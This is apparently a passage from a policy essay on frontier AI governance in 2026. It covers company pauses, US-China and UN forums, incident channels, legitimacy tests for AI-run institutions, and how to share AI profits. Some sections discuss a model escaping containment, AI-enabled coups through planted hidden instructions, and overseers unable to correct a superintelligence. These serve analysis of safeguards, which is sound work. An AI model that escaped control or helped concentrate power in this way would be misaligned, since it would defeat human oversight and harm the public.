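OpenAI has slowed down on its own more than its arguments about competition might suggest. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

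OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up the release even though no rival had promised to hold back in return.

The pauses were short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Even if the two had stopped all of OpenAI's progress for 25 days, and effective compute would otherwise have grown tenfold in a year, OpenAI would have given up a gain of about 17 percent. OpenAI paused to fix its own containment failures, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would wait for safety research in general. They do show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its place among the leaders.

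Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release new models in November, the month Amodei's second essay appeared. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company had promised to stop releasing models, and Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast. But without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a release has been paced.

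The two companies have cooperated most visibly on security. On December 5 they published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and have not published their methods or named the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were not affected. Both will switch their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

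This is much closer to sharing incident reports than to limiting progress, because the companies warned the public about a danger but did not promise to build anything more slowly. The discoveries came from models that nobody outside the companies could use, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered those models. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could at least see such models during training.

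### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the companies want protection from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his rivals.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that he has not delayed selling Anthropic's shares to the public because of it. In Karpf's view, Anthropic is winning the race, and its chief executive wants the government to make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law places them in banks, but a company could ask voluntary evaluators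 to leave. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, some will eventually apply for engineering jobs at the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is some evidence against Karpf's objection. METR had access to OpenAI's records and published a finding that made the incident look far worse. But OpenAI was already under intense public pressure by then, and evaluators might find it harder to publish bad news about a model unknown outside the company. A law that guaranteed evaluators' access and pay would answer most of Karpf's objection, and Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

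Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also argues that a leading company can do more to make the industry safer, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The July petition gives him some support, because hundreds of people at rival companies signed it, and a rule that simply protected Anthropic would be bad for them.

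The design of a limit would be a better guide to whom it favors than anyone's motives. Suppose a follower has half as much effective compute as the leader. If both grow tenfold a year, the follower is 3.6 months behind. If a rule holds both to threefold growth, the follower is 7.6 months behind, so the rule more than doubles the leader's head start. A fixed ceiling on capability would shrink the lead, because the leader would have to wait at the ceiling while the others caught up. The 2013 race model suggests that a longer lead could make the leader more careful, so a limit on growth may still be good for safety. But it would also create the moat that the administration complained about, and a leader would give up much more by accepting a ceiling than by accepting a limit on growth.

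## 2025 to 2026: Which governments set the rules

Amodei and Altman both want governments to help set the pace of AI development, but governments disagree about which of them should write the rules. The United States wants to lead and rejects any global regulator. China has proposed a world organisation, and the UN offers talks open to every country. About 20 smaller powers have begun writing texts without waiting for the United States or China. So far only domestic and EU laws bind frontier developers. The international agreements consist of declarations, discussions and a channel for warnings, with no penalty for ignoring them.

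### Washington's rules at home

President Trump has relied heavily on executive orders, including one on AI in June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with the 2023 order on reporting large training runs. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He targeted the states because some have moved faster than Congress, and California's frontier AI law is already in force.

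Congress has rival bills to choose from. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require people who evaluate models to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

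The draft is also weaker than what Amodei asked for in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block models that failed outside tests. The word "imminent" would cause particular trouble during the transition. If tests showed that a model could do nearly all of its developer's research, the danger would come mainly from the successors it might build over the following year. A judge could reasonably find that no catastrophe was imminent, and by the time one was, the system might be much harder to control.

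Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The White House has backed a company pledge, dated September 29, that is only "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk its reputation but not a fine. The pledge also would not protect companies from antitrust suits if they used it to agree to slow down.

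On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The choice of Clayton suggests that the administration sees AI mainly as a security matter. A task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but imposing lasting new duties on companies would generally require a law.

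Trump's own statements on AI have varied. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump has been more consistent about global rules. He told the UN on September 22 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, objected to "a globalist scheme of control", and the administration has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

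A reasonable argument for this position is that American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but could not remove the head of a world agency. But foreigners cannot remove the American government either, and its export controls already determine which of them can buy advanced chips. Washington is more willing to set rules for other countries than to accept rules from them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

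Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and are due to meet again in Miami in December. After the first meeting, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. US-based specialists were more doubtful in DigiChina's Stanford forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which described the promise of the new channels for talks as uncertain.

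The clearest official text dates from September. On the weekend before Xi's state visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed how each country might notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The White House then issued a fact sheet on the visit. As Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports, it announced three things:

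- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November
- a communication channel for incidents
- an agreement to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"

The Chinese government also announced the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

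Neither the U.S. nor China has explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

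In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The US-China channel has no comparable trigger for notification, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

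Most of what is known about later events comes from remarks by American officials. On November 10 Bessent said the two governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and create a direct line for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. No report of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. The White House seems to count the September talks as the first exchange, since it referred to a "next exchange".

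BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", but said Trump did not define superintelligence. This is weak evidence of an agreement. Since both governments now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, guardrails for it could apply to a customer-service chatbot or to a system that designs its own successors.

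The reported understanding on military AI is a little more specific. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also stated a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's defences that automatically shoot down an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second.

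Either version would go further than the understanding of November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets takes part in the decision but has little control over it. An outside inspector would also struggle to tell whether a human had approved a strike before the weapon fired.

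### China's programme

At the Washington summit, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). China prefers a forum that includes more countries. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. A year later, at its annual AI conference there, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

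Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media credited these partnerships with pushing Washington into talks. That explanation makes Beijing look influential, and AI was already on the agenda in May. The partnerships could still matter, because China can offer countries without frontier developers strong open-weight models that they can use immediately. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models may also find Chinese technical standards easier to adopt.

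It is harder to tell whether China would accept limits on itself. An organisation devoted to cooperation could train officials and share software for years without asking to inspect a Chinese data centre. The proposal would become a serious alternative to an inspectorate only if China agreed to let foreigners check its largest training runs.

China already requires companies to register many public AI services and assess their security. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, the standards could apply to models that a company never releases, which most existing rules don't cover.

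That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not binding, and the party publishes many warnings that change little, but it is evidence that China's leaders would not dismiss such a risk. A government that takes the risk seriously has its own reason to want a working incident channel.

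### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can regulate anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, and companies, researchers and civil society also take part. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against.

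The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, when the panel presented a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations, harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network to train officials and an initiative on AI's environmental effects.

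Hickok and colleagues call the UN a leading force in AI governance, which is fair for human rights and for poorer countries' access to AI. But none of Guterres's four initiatives would slow or inspect a frontier developer. The panel came closer to addressing frontier development in September, when it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech to world leaders (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

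On September 23 the Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. ABC News reported that he and Amodei said companies should not set the rules alone.

The session was only a briefing, and the United States could veto any binding resolution that resembled the global regulation Trump had rejected the day before.

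The same veto affects who will lead the UN's work on AI. Guterres leaves at the end of 2026. The Security Council recommends a successor and the General Assembly appoints them, so any of the five permanent members can block a candidate. Candidates have included Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and Michelle Bachelet, a former UN human rights chief. In 2021 Bachelet's office recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. A Secretary-General can draw attention to a danger and bring governments together, but any candidate who campaigned for a strong AI regulator would have needed to avoid a US veto.

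### Countries that acted without either power

On September 21, 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

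The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

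That last request is unusually close to what the transition would need, because governments would meet when AI reaches certain capabilities rather than on a fixed date. But the text defines no thresholds, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to building the institution. Testing before release would also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

A second text came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the Dutch version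 adds verification to them.

Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed this declaration alongside governments. They promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That phrase covers models that the September call would miss, because the call is limited to public release. The companies promise less on testing than the September signatories wanted. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practice, which leaves much of the testing to the developer's judgement.

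*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

These countries do have some power. Eight of the 20 countries whose leaders or ministers first signed the September call belong to the EU, which can already fine developers under its AI Act. The Netherlands can refuse to export the machines that print advanced chips. Aguirre wants every country to close its market to companies that fail basic safety requirements, and a threat from the whole EU would be expensive to ignore. But excluding developers would also deprive European hospitals and companies of the best models, and Washington might retaliate.

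Canada and Norway are considering another way to gain influence. In March 2026 they agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed around safety from the start (the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026)). If they succeeded, they would have a model that no foreign government could withdraw. But the project would need far more money and computing power than either country has committed to frontier AI.

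### Coalitions led by the United States

The United States rejects global governance of AI but forms smaller groups with other countries. At Evian, France, in June 2026, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to the strongest American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). The scheme would be valuable to a country worried about losing that access, but it would also give Washington influence over that country's AI policy, because a government that wants to remain a trusted partner has less reason to exclude an American developer from its market.

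In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the September call, while Britain and Japan signed in Paris. Middle powers are therefore joining several groups instead of choosing a side.

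| Forum | Who belongs | What exists | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | One country | Executive orders, company pledge, competing bills | Orders bind agencies; the pledge has no legal force |
| EU | 27 countries | AI Act | Binding law, with fines |
| US-China talks | Two countries | Dialogue and incident channel announced | No published duties |
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members | Scientific reports and discussion | Nothing |
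| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five with vetoes | Briefing in September 2026 | Could bind all states, but has not done so |
| China's world organisation | Open to other countries, as proposed | Proposal from 2025 | No known duties for developers |
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Requests to companies and governments | Nothing |
| Paris declaration | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | Promises on disclosure, shutdown and incident reports | Nothing |
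| G7 | Seven countries | Promise to coordinate; access scheme under discussion | Nothing |
| San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine partners | Agreement to protect AI technology | Depends on each member's own laws |

### If an American model caused damage in China

Suppose an unreleased American model escaped during a test and shut down part of the power grid in Chongqing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a promise in Paris to share timely information about serious incidents, but nobody could fine them for breaking it. Google and Meta have not signed it. California gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The EU might have no authority, because the model was never on the European market.

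The US government could use the new channel to warn Beijing within the hour, but it has published no rule requiring this. It might hesitate because the warning could reveal what the unreleased model can do, and perhaps an unrepaired software flaw. Without a warning, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and have to guess whether it was deliberate.

A prompt explanation could prevent a dangerous mistake if Chinese officials believed it, and they would be more likely to believe it if the two countries had already exchanged reports about smaller incidents. The channel may therefore be the most useful thing these forums have produced, even though it would not slow AI development. Its value depends on the two governments agreeing in advance on what should trigger its use.

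### OpenAI's coalition or a global agency

In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a framework built around a US-led forum of governments and technical experts. In September, the company called for a US-led coalition to coordinate global standards for advanced AI, including AI that improves itself.

*OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (Curi, 2026) describes a system in which safety institutes around the world would help set standards through the American centre at the Commerce Department. Countries would classify incidents the same way and use common methods to track, report and respond to alignment failures. The system would cover incidents both during testing and after release, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

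This could begin quickly, since the institutes already work together and most leading developers are American. But the host, the Commerce Department's centre, has instructions to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A country that wanted a stricter test would have to persuade an agency whose job includes protecting the companies being tested. OpenAI is one of those companies, and Curi expects industry recommendations to strongly influence the US approach to China.

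In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, object that Altman's July article did not mention the UN. Both were involved in the advisory body whose work led to the UN panel and Dialogue. They propose an independent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and let them exchange information about frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

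Much of this work also appears in OpenAI's plan, and both proposals would build on the network of safety institutes. The proposals differ mainly on who would be in charge. Chesterman and Hall argue that most states cannot regulate frontier AI themselves and would end up importing rules they had no part in writing. They think companies should give advice but not set the rules.

Their agency would also start with only some countries. They think waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis, so a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies should begin without letting the United States or China delay it. The September signatories could be the core of such a coalition. But an agency without the two leading AI powers could not inspect most frontier laboratories. It could train regulators and compare test results, while laboratories outside its reach kept making the decisions that worried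 its members.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's plan for democracies to agree among themselves first. A biological weapon designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, including countries the members distrust, and people are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were designed for rivals as well as friends. Among other steps, he wants a UN General Assembly process on verification, and he wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards.

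Ryan also notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation. He takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early, but it also counts against his side, because it shows that a broad process can spend years on a text that one powerful country then refuses.

Amodei could answer that his plan does include later talks with China, and that a small group can set standards sooner than a large one. But if democracies wrote the rules first and then presented them to Beijing, China would have good reason to see them as a way to preserve the American lead, and OpenAI's coalition would face the same problem.

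The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a different order, in which the rival powers agree first. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament conference, and inspections could not have spread to most of the world without that agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes, including stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament. Smaller powers will have more influence over any joint draft on AI from Washington and Beijing if they have already decided what they want in return for signing.

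## After superintelligence: Questions for law, economics and political theory

Even if the United States, China and the smaller powers all signed a treaty, it would leave open who should control superintelligence and who should share the wealth it produces. No world institution can settle these questions. National courts, tax law and company law already deal with parts of them, but nobody wrote those laws for machines far more capable than the people in charge.

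### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A surgeon needs a patient's consent before a risky operation, and a developer of superintelligence would put everyone at risk. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that some researchers think it is impermissible to impose this risk without humanity's explicit consent. But literal consent cannot settle whether to proceed or halt. If each of eight billion people had a veto, one refusal could block either choice, and some people with diseases that better AI might cure would not agree to wait.

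The philosopher John Rawls offered a weaker test, under which political power is legitimate if reasonable citizens could endorse the basic rules for using it. They must be able to follow the reasons for those rules, but they don't all have to agree to them.

Representation is more practical. Elected governments already accept risks on their citizens' behalf, for example when they license nuclear power stations. But a government represents only its own people, and many governments are not elected. It is also hard to decide how much weight each country's vote should have. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, while votes in proportion to population would give India and China about 35 percent between them.

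Knowing best does not give someone the right to command. The philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no right to dictate the patient's diet. The same applies to an AI company that understands the risks better than voters do, and to a superintelligence that understands everything better than they do.

Emergency authority would be quicker. In Rome, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months to save the existing order, but not to change it. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Roman dictators gave up power partly because others could punish them if they did not, and emergency powers since then have often outlasted the emergency.

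An emergency can justify a pause more easily than it can justify building superintelligence, because a government can end a mistaken pause but may not be able to take back control from a superintelligence.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most American and British adults would support strict limits on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults, 64 percent wanted superintelligence either never built or not built until it is proven safe. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group, and 60 percent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

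Both organisations campaign for limits, and it is easy to agree that a dangerous product should be made safe first. The two countries also have only about 5 percent of the world's population.

Answers to a more concrete question suggest that the unease is real. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57 percent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and only 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). But someone can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence.

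Petitions are weaker evidence. The Statement on Superintelligence had about 68,000 signatures in late 2025 and more than 133,000 by the following spring. Signers are self-selected, so the total mostly measures the campaign's reach.

### Six tests for a joint project

*Cognitive Comparability* proposes six criteria for any body that gives an AI system a role in government, and first applies them to existing institutions such as central banks. The criteria can also be applied to Forethought's proposed joint project, in which a few democracies would own the leading AI developer.

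| Criterion | What it requires | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Citizens can assess the reasons for its power | Voters in founding countries can; most of humanity has no vote |
| **Accountability** | Overseers can see decisions, demand reasons and punish failure | Founders can demand reasons, but the United States could block a penalty against itself |
| **Corrigibility** | People can correct it or shut it down | Founders' leaders could switch off the data centres |
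| **Non-domination** | Nobody has unchecked power over others, even if they never use it | Outsiders have only a promise to respect their sovereignty |
| **Subsidiarity** | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | It controls only very large training runs, but can change the limit |
| **Resilience** | Its failure would not bring down everything else | Data centres in several countries, but one dominant project |

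The project does best on corrigibility and worst on non-domination. It would do worse if the founders began to rely on the AI for advice, because checks that normally work separately would fail together. When a central bank is secretive, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation hit the target and appoint someone else. Suppose instead that the project's AI recommends a new compute limit for reasons no human can follow. The founders could not judge the reasons and might not be able to tell afterwards whether the advice was good, so they would not know when to use the off switch.

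Overseers could judge the AI by its record instead of its reasoning, as people trust a pharmacist without understanding the chemistry. But a superintelligence might influence the measures its overseers use. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings would help them follow reasoning that is hidden, but not reasoning that is beyond human understanding.

The project's powers would also tend to grow. Governments might willingly hand over more tasks because the AI did them well, or let it exceed its mandate in a crisis and approve the breach afterwards. A right to object may not stop this. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the EU objected that a proposed law on strikes went beyond the EU's role. The European Commission could have continued with the proposal despite the objections. It withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among governments.

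One could object that these criteria come from democratic theory, so an authority nobody can understand was bound to fail them. *Cognitive Comparability* replies that the criteria were not designed to produce failure, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. This only partly answers the objection, because no existing institution is so far beyond its overseers' understanding. Someone who cared only about good outcomes could reject the criteria, but would still need a way to recognise a bad outcome.

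The paper suggests limiting such an AI to tasks whose results people can measure, and having several AI systems check each other. The second idea works only if the systems don't have the same flaws, which is hard to guarantee if their developers use similar data and methods.

### How a small group could seize power

A coup normally needs many people, and some of them may refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire and officials can leak the plan. AI could remove this check in several ways.

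A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated in one country, company or even person. The takeover could begin legally, with a government buying the systems to save money.

It could also begin in secret. An insider at a developer might plant hidden instructions in a model that armed forces later use, or hackers might take over the system that commands those forces. Generals could believe they were in control until the machines stopped following their orders.

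A company might not need an army at first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside knows what it can do. The group could use the model to develop cyberweapons and plan their next steps.

Economic growth could have a similar effect without any coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers two groups on the same growth curve, with one further along. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's stays constant if growth is exponential and rises if growth is faster than that. In Ord's equation with r = 2 and k = 1, for example, the leader's output after t years could be 1/(10 − t) and the follower's 1/(11 − t). The leader starts with 10 percent more. After nine years it has twice as much, and after 9.9 years eleven times as much. Something would probably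 interrupt such growth, but the leader might already have used its wealth to buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations.

Anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI, because no group of humans could restrain it. A human coup could therefore make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself.

### Safeguards against a takeover

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, oversee autonomous weapons. A court or legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. He would ban both police and soldiers from using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He also wants anyone facing legal action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

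Within companies, he suggests more separation of powers than private firms usually have. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, is an existing example. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could also watch for secret use of internal models, provided they could see who instructed the models.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes its safeguards from constitutional law. It proposes oversight bodies that can demand documents, a list of decisions that AI may never make, and powers that expire unless someone renews them. Expiry is useful because supporters of a power must keep persuading others to renew it. But it works only if AI systems stop when their authorisation runs out, so it would need hardware controls like those described earlier.

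Recent military use shows how such safeguards can fail. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document about how it should behave, which lets it refuse some orders much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document covers the general-access models but may not cover the versions the military uses. By several accounts, US Central Command still used Claude as its main AI tool during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, despite a government-wide ban, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. If a government cannot quickly remove a product it has banned, an off switch for a superintelligence that runs hospitals and power grids might be unusable in practice.

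*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI could make law more consistent, but that perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to change. In 1955, Rosa Parks could break Alabama's segregation law by staying in her seat. She would have had less opportunity to disobey if the bus had been designed not to move until she stood up.

### Sharing the gains

Pledges such as the windfall clause depend on companies agreeing to them. Governments have other ways to share the gains, and each depends on where the new wealth appears.

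**Taxes** are the most familiar option. Amodei expects that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, many people will need long-term income support, perhaps a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. But a tax on profits raises little from companies that grow quickly without making a profit. Anthropic, for example, still made an operating loss although its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

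**Public equity** avoids this problem because a fund that owns shares gains when their price rises. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which would give each person their own investments. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a fund could already buy some. The fund would also share any losses; Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price within about a week. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* objects that OpenAI's plan is "strongest on redistribution after concentration and weakest on preventing concentration". A fund with voting shares could give the public some control, but it could also give a president control of the leading developer.

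**A global fund** could pay people in countries with no AI companies. It would need either a treaty or shares that someone donated.

**Allotted compute** would give people the use of AI instead of money, an idea Altman raised in 2024. Epoch AI counts computing power equal to about 20 million H100s worldwide. An equal split would give each person about three and a half minutes a day on one chip. Many people would probably rent out their share for a small income that varied with the price of computing. The owners of the data centres would still control the machines.

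The choice also affects politics. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its money came from a few AI companies, it might listen to those companies instead. Personal capital accounts give people some protection, since a government would have to take them away openly.

### Where the profits are booked

Suppose an American company makes $1 trillion in profit from AI. It earns $400 billion from American customers, $1 billion from Kenyan customers and the other $599 billion from customers elsewhere. One small country taxes profits at 10 percent, and every other country taxes them at 21 percent, the current US federal rate. The company might book all its profit at home, or it might move its patents and model weights to a subsidiary in the low-tax country and book $800 billion there. Governments could also agree to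 tax profits where the customers are.

| Where governments tax the profit | United States | Low-tax country | Kenya | Everyone else | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | $210bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | $210bn |
| 80% in the low-tax country | $42bn | $80bn | 0 | 0 | $122bn |
| Where the customers are | $84bn | 0 | $0.2bn | $126bn | $210bn |

The company sells the same services to the same people in every row, but American tax revenue varies by a factor of five. Kenya gets nothing in the first two rows. A tax based on where customers live is fairer to countries without AI companies, but even then Kenya gets less than $4 a person because its people have little to spend on AI.

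Suppose a global fund owns 10 percent of the company, which pays out all its profit after tax. The fund receives between $79 billion and $88 billion, depending on the row. That is about $10 for every person in the world, and more than $500 million for Kenya. Equal payments from a fund would therefore help Kenya more than a customer-based tax, and would depend much less on where the company books its profit. But if the $800 billion went to a separate company that the fund did not own, the payment would fall to about $2 a person.

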